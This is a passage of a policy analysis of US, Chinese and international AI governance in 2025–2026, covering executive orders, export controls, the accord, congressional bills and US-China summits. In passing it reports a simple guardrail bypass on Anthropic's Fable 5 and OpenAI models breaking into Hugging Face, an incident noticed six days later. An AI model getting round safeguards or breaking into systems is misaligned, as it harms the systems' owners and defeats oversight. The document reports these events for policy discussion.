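A month later, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. This went well beyond refusing to pause, and further than Biden, who wanted the armed forces to make good use of whatever the companies built.

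On his first day back in office, in January 2025, Trump revoked a Biden order that had asked developers to evaluate their models for safety and report on those with possible military uses. Weeks later, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the future would be won "by building" and not "by hand-wringing about safety", according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026).

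In the AI Action Plan, which followed in July 2025, the White House wrote that the country was "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI and must "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" (Klare 2026, *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*). Michael Kratsios, Trump's technology adviser, took the same view abroad, saying in India in February 2026 that "we totally reject global governance of AI" (Telegraph India, *We reject global AI governance*).

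The Action Plan treats regulation mainly as something that slows a country down. Biden's officials had assumed that the country could test AI systems and still lead in AI, and by mid-2026 Trump's officials were gradually returning to that view.

### An order Trump refused and then signed

Klare attributes the change partly to models that got around their developers' guardrails and partly to the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos. Defence against AI-enabled cyberattacks had become a national security priority, and the government couldn't prepare for models it hadn't seen.

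Trump was due to sign an order on testing advanced models on May 21. He called off the signing hours before the ceremony because he didn't want to "get in the way" of America's lead over China, Fortune (2026) reported. He signed a weaker version on June 2. The May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before other partners received it, while some in the industry had wanted 14 days. The final order allowed up to 30 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

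The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the text of the order, describes a voluntary process:

1. Agencies design classified tests of how well models can carry out cyberattacks, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which ones count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer may ask whether a model it is working on is covered.
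3. If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure, for example, can fix their systems first.

The order states that nothing in this process authorises mandatory licensing or approval of new models. In a social media post quoted by PBS, the White House added, "We are NOT conducting oversight of all new models".

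The NSA's tests did not require companies to slow down. A company could keep training its next model while the NSA examined the current one, and it could refuse to take part. The tests covered only cyber abilities, so a model that was poor at hacking but good at building its own successor would pass, although the employees who signed the July letter were most worried about that kind of model.

A few days later, Trump issued a memorandum on AI in national security. It told agencies to adopt frontier models quickly, but it also required rigorous testing and let the government end contracts with suppliers whose conduct repeatedly conflicted with its policies. Klare sees both documents as a shift toward more caution, though the caution was mostly about whether American agencies could rely on the AI they bought.

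### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 12, ten days after the administration signed the voluntary order, the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get approval before any foreign national used its two strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Tells Axios He Doesn’t See Anthropic as US Security Threat* (2026). Mythos was the more dangerous of the two, and Fable was a version of it with extra guardrails for public use.

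Anthropic couldn't check its users' citizenship, so it blocked everyone. The company said it received about 90 minutes' warning and no specifics, according to *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026), a partisan account from Freedom Bunker.

The government was acting on a report from Amazon, which had found a way around Fable's guardrails and said it gave users the abilities of Mythos. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that Anthropic called the methods "simple" and said other companies' public models had similar weaknesses. That is a good argument against singling out one company, but it doesn't make the weakness in Fable harmless, because a simple way around the guardrails matters more when the model behind them is unusually good at breaking into computers.

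The dispute eased quickly. Trump was asked a week later whether Anthropic was a threat to national security, and he said, "not now, but a week ago, maybe" (Quartz (2026)). He told Axios (2026) that he didn't want to shut the company down, because America was beating China "by a lot". In late June the government let selected American organisations use Mythos again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on standards and releases for future models, and report malicious activity, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

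The White House also asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 at first only to a small number of approved partners. OpenAI agreed but said this kind of process should not become the "long-term default". Sam Altman said he did not like the government picking the customers.

This was the first major use of American export control law against AI models instead of chips or other hardware. As The Straits Times pointed out, the government had to use that law because it had no safety law written for AI. Export control law was a poor fit because it depends on who is using a product. If Anthropic had been able to tell its American users from its foreign ones, an American criminal could have kept using Fable legally.

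In May, Trump refused to sign an order because he feared losing the lead over China. Three weeks later, his Commerce Department forced the best American models offline. The two decisions can be reconciled, because the directive restricted access to finished models but didn't stop Anthropic from training new ones, and a country trying to stay ahead has good reason to keep its best hacking tools from its rivals.

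But the directive also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company relies on its models to write most of its code, so losing the newest ones probably slowed its research a little. The suspension also hurt another of the administration's aims, getting other countries to build on American technology. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) warned that foreign governments and companies might conclude they shouldn't depend on American AI. Brookings argued that the United States can't export all its AI technology while denying foreigners the most advanced models.

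### A framework nobody could read

Over the summer, officials worked out the details of the voluntary process with the companies. They shared a draft with the leading developers in late July but did not publish it, according to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). When the White House met AI companies on August 4, Senate Democrats complained of "unpredictable" governance (Gioino, 2026, *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance*).

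The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, described the result as a "secret, de facto licensing system" in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). "Licensing" fairly describes what happened to Fable, Mythos and GPT-5.6, even though the June order disclaims any licensing requirement. A company that has seen the government pull a competitor's product from the market with 90 minutes' notice may not feel free to decline a voluntary review.

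The framework exempted Chinese open-weight models, which people can download and run themselves. The administration had considered acting against these models, but American technology companies objected. One practical argument for the exemption is that no government can recall a model that thousands of people have already copied. But the exemption left American developers facing more restrictions in the United States than their Chinese competitors, which should be hard to defend for anyone who believes that regulation gives China the advantage.

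### September's replies

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a pause on September 8, four days before Amodei's essay. "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said. The Center for American Progress pointed out that this objection would no longer apply if China agreed to pause. Bessent might also have used it to avoid saying whether a pause would be a good idea.

Trump went further after the essay appeared, writing on September 14 that a "SICK conspiracy" was under way against AI and data centres, and that only China was happy about it. He told an audience in Los Angeles by phone that fears of an AI takeover were "a hoax". He also wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", according to the Associated Press's *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails* (2026).

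Trump had been less absolute the day before, when he told reporters that "we can put guardrails" and, asked whether he was minimising the risks, replied, "I'm not downplaying" (Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026)). House Speaker Mike Johnson also accepted the need for some safety measures but wanted technology companies to take the lead (WYSO).

Trump also argued that the government already has "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies. The June suspension showed that it has some power over them. But prosecutors usually act after the damage is done, and a safeguard that depends on one president's judgment lasts only until he leaves office.

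He also wrote that the United States was leading every other country "by a lot" and gave this as a reason not to interfere. But a large lead makes it safer to slow down for a while. If the lead were only a few weeks, the fear of losing it would better explain his refusal. His position would be consistent if he believed that China could catch up very quickly, or that the risks of AI are too small to justify any delay. His use of the word "hoax" suggests he believes the latter.

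### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks has made the most sustained attack on the companies' motives. He was Trump's AI adviser until March 2026 and now co-chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) reprints the accusation approvingly.

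In August 2026 he attacked the idea of an AI regulator modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded body that oversees American stockbrokers. He called it a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences, and predicted that models would wait in line for tests while China won. The Trump administration was itself considering such a regulator, according to a July Bloomberg report that Lau and colleagues cite.

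When Amodei and Altman called for pacing AI development in September, Sacks told them to "go ahead". In a post quoted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), he argued that Anthropic and OpenAI have a duopoly at the frontier and so can slow its progress whenever they like. He said they should stop pretending that they need permission, an antitrust exemption, or evaluators to police competitors who are further behind. He added that both companies face huge liability if their products enable a serious cyberattack, so making them more reliable is good business. If the companies didn't slow down, he wrote, people would know that the appeal was "another bid for regulatory capture" or an "election-season psyop".

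Vance was suspicious too. He said that companies begging the government to regulate them felt "like a bit of a Trojan horse".

The companies' main answer is the familiar argument that slowing down alone would put any of them at too great a disadvantage. Experts who spoke to Nolan in July said the companies wanted neutral checks, with the same rules for everyone at the same time. Altman wrote on the weekend of Amodei's essay that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", and that the companies would need the government's help with international coordination. Altman thus concedes part of Sacks's point, because his statement implies that American companies could do a good deal without the government. Anthropic has since delayed training its next model and adopted a short waiting period.

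Sacks's advice also has problems. He wrote that the easiest way not to build superintelligence is for the companies "to agree not to build it", but antitrust law might forbid such an agreement between competitors, and he opposes an exemption. He also warned in August that delays in testing would let China win. If that is right, a voluntary slowdown by the two leading companies should worry him just as much. He could reasonably reply that companies can end a voluntary slowdown in a day, whereas a government agency tends to stay, but that argument concerns bureaucracy more than China.

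Sacks's argument about liability is only partly convincing. Companies lose customers and lawsuits when their products misbehave, but OpenAI faced the same incentives in July and its models still broke into Hugging Face. He also says that METR, the evaluator, is too close to Anthropic's investors and staff to be independent. If so, the government could use its own testers, although Sacks also objects to a government approval process.

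Trump's version of the charge conflicts with his adviser's. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reported that Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". The leading companies would be unlikely to seek rules that would bankrupt them for selfish reasons.

### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

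On September 29, the heads or senior executives of the largest AI companies met Trump at the White House. Six companies signed a one-page accord promising four layers of control over their models: monitoring during training and use, an internal team to make sure the monitoring works, audits by an outside firm, and reviews by the board of directors. Trump called these promises "morally binding", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*.

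The same day, he ordered agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). Officials may now call an ordinary chatbot "super intelligence," while Sanders and Casar want to ban "superintelligence" in the older sense.

Trump said that he would "never stifle the growth" of AI and that the contest with China would have a winner and a loser, with probably no second place (Mint's *Trump's AI game plan*). The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as a shift from June's closer scrutiny to "self-policing". The accord includes outside audits, which resemble the first step of Amodei's plan. But it is a moral obligation with no penalty for breaking it, and none of its four layers limits how fast a company may improve its models.

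On October 4 Trump created a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include Emil Michael, who had led the Pentagon's negotiations with Anthropic. The force must first report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. Putting an intelligence chief in charge reflects how far AI policy has become security policy. Senator Mark Warner welcomed Clayton's appointment but said nobody knew whether the new role would include setting safety standards or reviewing advanced models (MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force*). The force has since given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors.

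In November Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that "we have to watch it" and be very careful in managing AI's "bad elements". He also said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" and would not let anyone "control and stifle SI" (Hürriyet Daily News, *US opposes globalist regulation of AI*, 2026). His objection evidently doesn't extend to every international arrangement, since he and Xi Jinping had agreed in September to set up a channel for handling AI incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

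### What Congress would let the government stop

Congress has passed none of the major proposals on frontier AI. The table compares what each would let the government stop. It draws mainly on WLRN and on *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), published by the newsletter Transformer on December 4.

| Proposal | What the government could stop | Notable feature |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July version | A company's AI development, if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk" | Sponsors from both parties |
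| FRONTIER Act, revised version | Dangerous models | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | The release of any advanced model without prior approval | A full licensing system |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | The release of a dangerous model, and growth in capabilities beyond set bounds | Government evaluators inside companies |
| AI Kill Switch Act | AI products already in use | Companies must keep a way to shut models down |
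| Sanders and Casar's bill | Any development of superintelligence | A permanent ban |

The revised FRONTIER Act, MONITOR and SAFE AI would each put a new regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws. Leaving those laws in place is a big change since the summer. The package that included the first FRONTIER Act would have blocked for three years any state laws on how companies build models, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

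Hashim and colleagues observe that Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would mostly turn the Trump administration's improvised approvals into law. Companies would at least know the rules in advance. Requiring a license before release might slow development indirectly by delaying income from new models, but a developer could still use an unreleased model to build the next one.

The SAFE AI Act is the only one of those three that directly addresses pacing. The bill would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body in the Commerce Department, require companies to keep the growth of their models' capabilities, or the resources they put into development, within set limits. The center could also require a certain amount of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. The draft has one Republican backer, Representative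 Celeste Maloy.

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after enactment, though the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. Even if the act became law in January 2027, most of it would not apply until mid-2028. Amodei thinks a dangerous swarm of AI agents could be possible much sooner.

Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, with 56 seats in the Senate and at least 259 in the House, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). They would need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate. Overriding a veto by Trump would take two-thirds of each house, so even if every Democrat voted in favour, they would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

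Some Republicans might agree to give the government the power to block models. Before the election, Senate Majority Leader John Thune and Senator Ted Cruz were negotiating a bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar that would let the government stop the release of unsafe models and let companies appeal to a federal court.

Sacks expects Democrats to use such a power for censorship, with regulators refusing to approve models until companies dealt with "disinformation" and dissenting opinions. Any licence carries this risk, because a company that needs approval has a reason to please the people who grant it. Court review would reduce the risk, as would limiting regulators to a narrow list of dangers. Companies already face a similar risk, because officials now decide cases one at a time under rules the public hasn't seen.

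### What voters want

Mundo Now's *Trump Rejects Slowing AI Development Despite Growing Warnings* (2026) cites an NBC News poll in which 70 percent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI. In an NBC exit poll in November, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidates. Michigan elected a senator, Abdul El-Sayed, who had called in October for a pause in frontier AI development "at an absolute minimum".

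The two NBC results are weak evidence about the argument over China because neither measures whether people would accept a slowdown if China might continue developing AI. Someone may worry about AI because of jobs, and a voter who cares about data centres may be thinking of electricity bills.

A poll commissioned by Transformer found that voters want the next president to support an AI slowdown, but those voters might still oppose one that China didn't join. Pollsters would need to ask about a slowdown with China and one without it separately, because Trump's warnings are about slowing down without China, while most campaigners for a halt want China to take part.

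## How China and other governments have responded

Neither Xi Jinping's main speech on AI in 2026 nor the Foreign Ministry's reply to Amodei's September essay offers a slowdown, but neither rules out a joint one. Chinese officials want AI to stay under human control and the United Nations to have an important part in governing it, and they treat American calls to slow down as a way of holding China back. American officials who reject a slowdown usually say that China would never agree to one, which is more definite than what Chinese officials have said.

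### What Beijing asks for

Chinese President Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai on July 17 that countries must keep AI "always under human control" (Xi 2026, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*). He called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and for constant work to "forestall loss of control". He also asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. He didn't name the United States, which justifies its chip controls on national security grounds.

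Xi wants AI to advance "with both speed and stability". He did not call for a slowdown or mention weapons or armed forces.

Xi's remarks about control resemble those of American safety researchers, but he may mean something else. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, explains that "control" in Chinese policy can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. A chatbot that refuses to discuss politics is under political control even if nobody can predict what it will do as an agent. Arcesati notes that the speech contains Xi's first known reference to loss of control over AI specifically, but she isn't sure that he shares the worries of the international AI safety community.

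Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a consultancy, thinks Chinese officials saw the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem while those models lagged behind. Now that the models are approaching the frontier, Xi has moved safety higher up in his speeches. But Lu says China still puts only modest requirements on the models and regulates mainly how people apply them.

On global rules, Xi asked countries to recognise the "important role of the United Nations" and to form a framework by consensus "at an early date". The appeal is aimed largely at developing countries, most of which have no frontier AI company and little say over the existing ones. Xi offered them 5,000 training places over five years. In June, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning had said that AI is not the exclusive domain of major countries, according to Xinhua's *AI not monopoly of major countries or arena of confrontation*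 (2026).

In the same speech, though, Xi celebrated the founding of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, a body in Shanghai that China had proposed. Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China told DigiChina that the organisation is a deliberate counterweight to Western-led bodies. She won't be convinced that it has real traction until a broader range of countries joins. China can support the UN as well, but it will have far more influence over its own organisation.

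If a slowdown required consensus, either China or the United States could block it, just as the consensus rule in Geneva lets any country block a weapons treaty.

### Beijing's replies to Amodei

China's Foreign Ministry gave a fairly restrained response to "We Must Pace the Frontier". On September 14, spokesperson Guo Jiakun complained of fearmongering and "vicious competition" and said all parties should work together on AI, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China’s AI development* (2026). He did not say whether China thought slowing down was a good idea.

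State media were harsher. The Global Times, a tabloid owned by the Communist Party's main newspaper, had published its "Cold War playbook" editorial the day before. It accused Amodei of trying to curb China through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies", according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI*. It also warned that shutting China out of AI innovation would make a loss of control more likely worldwide.

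According to 14ymedio's *China acusa a EE UU de librar una "guerra fría"*, the editorial listed three measures as evidence of a hidden agenda: the bans on selling China advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, the campaign against distillation, and tighter security to stop the theft of model weights, the numbers that hold what a model has learned. The editorial said Amodei wanted to strangle Chinese development first and negotiate a slowdown afterwards.

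That summary of Amodei's plan is hostile, but he does want to widen the American lead and thinks a wider lead would help later talks. The accusation leaves out that he would also let talks start early. The complaint about security is the weakest of the three, because better security only hurts someone who was counting on breaching it.

Accounts differ on what the Commerce Ministry was responding to. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports that the ministry called the essay "further proof" that the United States is pursuing technological hegemony. The Los Angeles Times reports that the ministry was instead responding to an advisory in which American security agencies accused Chinese developers of distilling American models. The ministry said that the charge was groundless and that many AI companies use distillation.

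Chinese commentators went on to argue that Amodei's call to slow down and Trump's refusal to do so are the same policy. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, quotes Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, who predicted that no company would actually slow down: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." Amodei and Trump both want America to stay ahead, but only Amodei wants American companies to improve their models more slowly, which is a large difference if the worry is losing control. In November, Anthropic announced a six-week delay to its next model, which is a small piece of evidence against Ma's prediction.

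Xin Qiang of Fudan University made a better objection in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), arguing that AI governance should not become a tool for locking in existing technological advantages. A slowdown that held each country at its current speed would do roughly that. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute described Beijing's difficulty in an NPR story carried by WYSO. She asked, if Washington wants help with frontier safety while restricting China's compute, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

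State media are better evidence of what the party wants people to hear than of what its leaders would accept in a negotiation. Less than two weeks after the editorial, Xi agreed in Washington to regular talks on AI.

### A security minister's fears

China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay on AI's dangers on the same Sunday as the editorial. Chen wrote that "certain nations and organizations" can now find software vulnerabilities at scale and carry out complex hacks, which poses "serious risks" to China's critical infrastructure, according to WYSO. He was referring to technology from companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. He also feared that "hostile forces" could use AI against China's political system, a danger with no close equivalent in the American debate.

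According to 14ymedio's report on the Chinese text, Chen called AI a new arena of rivalry between great powers. American officials describe Chinese AI in much the same way, and each side can cite the other's statements as evidence that it must move quickly.

Fear of American AI can also push China towards an agreement. When Anthropic gave a few organisations access to its Mythos model in April, Chinese officials at first suspected hype or an excuse to restrict Chinese access. Lee writes in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* that this scepticism turned into concern that American companies could build powerful hacking tools, withhold them from China and leave Chinese telecoms and logistics exposed. That gives China a reason to want common rules on misuse and a way to communicate in a crisis.

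It gives China an equally good reason to build its own equivalent of Mythos. Lee expects the Chinese government to tighten the rules on AI agents while pushing companies to develop them faster.

### China's own military AI

China's armed forces have planned for AI for years. The government's 2019 defence white paper said warfare was becoming more dependent on information technology and "intelligent warfare" was on the horizon. The state's policy of civil-military integration encourages private companies to develop AI that the armed forces can use. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* says Chinese-linked companies reportedly used AI and public data to sell information about American force movements during the war with Iran that began in February 2026. CSIS also expects Chinese planners to study how American cyber and space forces supported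 the air campaign.

In a 2021 position paper for the UN weapons talks, China urged major powers to be prudent with military AI and not to seek absolute military advantage. The paper also said that people must be able to suspend a weapon at any time.

A second Chinese paper, from 2022, proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. It described these as lethal, free of human intervention from start to finish, impossible to stop once launched, indiscriminate, and able to learn in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all five features to be banned, the ban would cover hardly any existing weapon. The drone that hit the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia may have chosen its own target, but nobody has suggested that it learned new abilities. A military could also avoid the ban by adding a way to stop a weapon after launch.

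China's position is closer to America's than the rhetoric suggests. Both governments are building military AI, both say that people should stay responsible for it, and neither has accepted a broad ban. One difference is that the Pentagon publishes its directive on autonomous weapons, including the tests and approvals it requires. China has published nothing comparable, so foreign governments have little besides general promises to judge it by.

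### What the United States and China have agreed

The two governments have discussed AI at four summits since 2024. Much of what people call an agreement is based on each government's own summaries.

| Summit | In both governments' accounts | In one government's account | Undefined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | People keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons; prudence in developing military AI | Nothing important | What counts as control |
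| Beijing, May 2026 | Nothing specific on AI at first | China: a dialogue on AI | Timing and agenda |
| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue on AI's risks and benefits; a channel for AI incidents | United States: both will call AI "super intelligence" | What counts as an incident, and what each side must report |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | A general wish to keep AI under human control | United States: people are always involved in military decisions that use AI | "Involved" and "major" |

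#### Lima

On November 16, 2024, in Peru, Presidents Biden and Xi promised to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar promise in 2022, so only China's commitment was new.

The promise covers the decision to use a nuclear weapon but doesn't clearly cover software that warns of an incoming attack or recommends a response. A president with ten minutes to decide could formally keep full control and still depend entirely on the software's output. The two leaders put the promise in summaries of their meeting, not in a treaty, and set up no way to check it.

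#### Beijing

Trump's visit to China in May 2026 was the first by an American president since his own in 2017. Afterwards China announced a dialogue on AI but gave no date, and CSIS noted the following week that the United States had issued no similar statement. Trump said the leaders had talked about shared safety standards. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said nobody had discussed export controls on chips, which is surprising because the head of Nvidia had joined the trip at the last minute.

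When asked about Chinese hacking, Trump said Xi had brought up American attacks on China, and added, "what they do, we do too." CSIS saw this as a notable public concession. By July, Fortune (2026) was reporting that both countries had agreed to the dialogue.

#### Washington

The September summit produced the clearest text so far. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the White House said the two countries had set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", would hold another exchange by November, and would establish a channel for incidents. The Chinese Foreign Ministry, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, described the results in nearly the same words. But it kept using the term "AI", although the White House said the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence". Since the two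 accounts differ even on what to call the technology, what each side says about harder questions deserves some caution.

They also agreed to speed up work on crisis communications between their armed forces, CBS News reported. Trump called for nuclear arms control talks that would include Russia, according to the White House's account, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The White House presented this as Trump's proposal, not as something Xi had accepted.

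Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody has explained which incidents would be serious enough for the new channel. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted by The Straits Times, asked whether a stolen model or a market crash would count, and who would be at each end of the channel.

The same article quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who wrote that if AI agents accidentally got into sensitive Chinese or American systems, it is unclear how one government would assure the other that the intrusion was not a deliberate attack.

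OpenAI's accident in July shows why a phone line might not be enough. The company noticed suspicious activity only six days after its models had finished breaking into Hugging Face. If the victim had been a Chinese power company, Washington would have had nothing to report for those six days, and a call from Beijing would have reached officials who knew less than the victim. A government could also order an attack and blame a runaway model. The line will be much more useful if companies have to report incidents quickly and both sides can exchange technical evidence.

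Before the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was also China's position, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Xi did not publicly confirm this. At the White House, he spoke of a shared responsibility to keep AI under human control, which is compatible with either leaving AI alone or adopting fairly strict rules.

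#### Shenzhen

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected that in November the United States and China would compare how they test advanced models before release, and he wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On November 16, three days before the presidents met, the Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips. Two Chinese ministries objected, but the meeting went ahead.

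The next day, Bessent announced a larger result, which he described in several ways during one television interview. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that people should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and that neither side should launch a "major military operation" without human involvement.

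These are very different promises. If people had to take part in any military decision made by AI, a ship's defences could not shoot down a missile on their own, and a drone that had lost its signal could not pick a target. Both armed forces would have to change their plans. If the promise covered only major operations, a president could order an invasion and let swarms of drones choose whom to kill, because a person's involvement in launching the invasion would satisfy the promise.

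The narrower promise would also fail to cover much of the danger of a flash war, which could start in an incident that nobody would call a major operation. The word "involved" is also weak, because it arguably covers an officer who watches a screen and could press a stop button.

China's published account doesn't settle which version is right, because it doesn't mention military decisions. According to Global Times (2026), relaying the state news agency Xinhua, Xi said that the two countries should coordinate on AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". Xi may have agreed to what Bessent described, since it fits China's 2021 paper, but so far Bessent is the only source for the military part of the agreement. In the same week, American diplomats in Geneva were arguing for nonbinding rules on autonomous weapons.

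Bessent said in an interview that competition between the two countries would not affect the agreement and that American companies must keep their lead. The two statements are consistent, because a promise about who gives orders in war doesn't slow anyone's research. Kyle Chan, now at the Brookings Institution, thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead made him more willing to talk, but told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

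Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could put the Shenzhen promise in writing. Trade will probably take up much of that meeting, since the November talks left tariff cuts and the future of the tariff truce unresolved.

### Europe and the Paris Call

The European Union's AI Act is the most far-reaching AI law of any large economy, but it doesn't apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. EU treaties leave national security to the member states, and lawmakers considered international law better suited to governing the use of force. If a company sells the same system to civilian customers, the Act covers that use.

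Because of this exemption, the Act can't directly stop a European army from getting a weapon that a rival has. It could still do so indirectly, by slowing the European companies whose general-purpose models the army might want. The Act does little for Europeans who fear autonomous weapons, who have to rely on national policy and the Geneva talks.

On November 9, 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, France's attempt at a wider agreement on safety. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

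A country could sign the Paris Call without slowing its AI development, so fear of falling behind is a poor reason not to sign. Because neither leading power has signed, the alerts would not automatically reach the two governments most likely to mistake an accident for an attack. Their own incident channel could fill that gap if they define its purpose.

### The UN's one-year deadline

On November 23, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework with independent oversight for managing AI's risks within a year, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. The proposal fits China's stated preference for the UN, though China might object to independent oversight if it involved inspecting Chinese data centres. The plan conflicts more directly with Trump's rejection of "globalist regulation".

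Guterres can't make any government take part, and his term ends on December 31, so a successor will have to try to meet the deadline. A year is also very short by UN standards. The Geneva talks, on a much narrower subject, have already taken 12 years.

### How middle powers see the rivalry

Britain has sided with different camps at different times. In February 2025, it and the United States refused to sign a declaration at the Paris AI summit that China and India both signed. The British government said the text was too vague about global governance and didn't deal adequately with national security. A government could object on those grounds whether it wanted faster AI development or stricter rules.

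A year later, at a conference on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, Britain and 34 other governments endorsed non-binding principles for using it responsibly. About 50 others attended but didn't sign, including the United States and China. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, told Reuters that governments faced a prisoner's dilemma, because they want responsible limits but don't want to restrict themselves while Russia and China move quickly. He said they should develop military AI and work on rules for it at the same time. Most of Ukraine's European supporters take roughly this view. They accept the ceded-advantage argument for weapons but don't see it as a reason to refuse every limit.

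India has been more hostile to binding rules. It was one of four countries to vote against the General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023, and it has argued that existing humanitarian law is enough and that a new treaty would be premature. India borders two nuclear-armed rivals, China and Pakistan, so it has a worry about falling behind similar to the American one.

India may also worry, as Americans don't, that a deal between the United States and China to freeze frontier AI at its present level would be discriminatory. India never signed the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it regards as discriminatory because the treaty lets five countries keep their nuclear weapons and forbids all others to build any. An AI freeze could look much the same to India, with two countries keeping their advantage instead of five.

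## Whether China is racing, and what a pause would cost

Americans who oppose a slowdown usually assume that China is trying to reach superintelligence first and is close enough to succeed if the United States slows down. Beijing promises both speed and caution in its official statements, so they can't confirm this. Better evidence comes from what China funds, what its companies say they want, and how well their models perform.

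### Who gains from the race story

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies the risks of frontier AI, made the best-known case against the assumption that China is racing in a 2025 paper, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the story of China racing to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". In The Wire China, he and the researcher Kristy Loke argued that American companies are racing each other to AGI and using the prospect of Chinese AGI to justify it.

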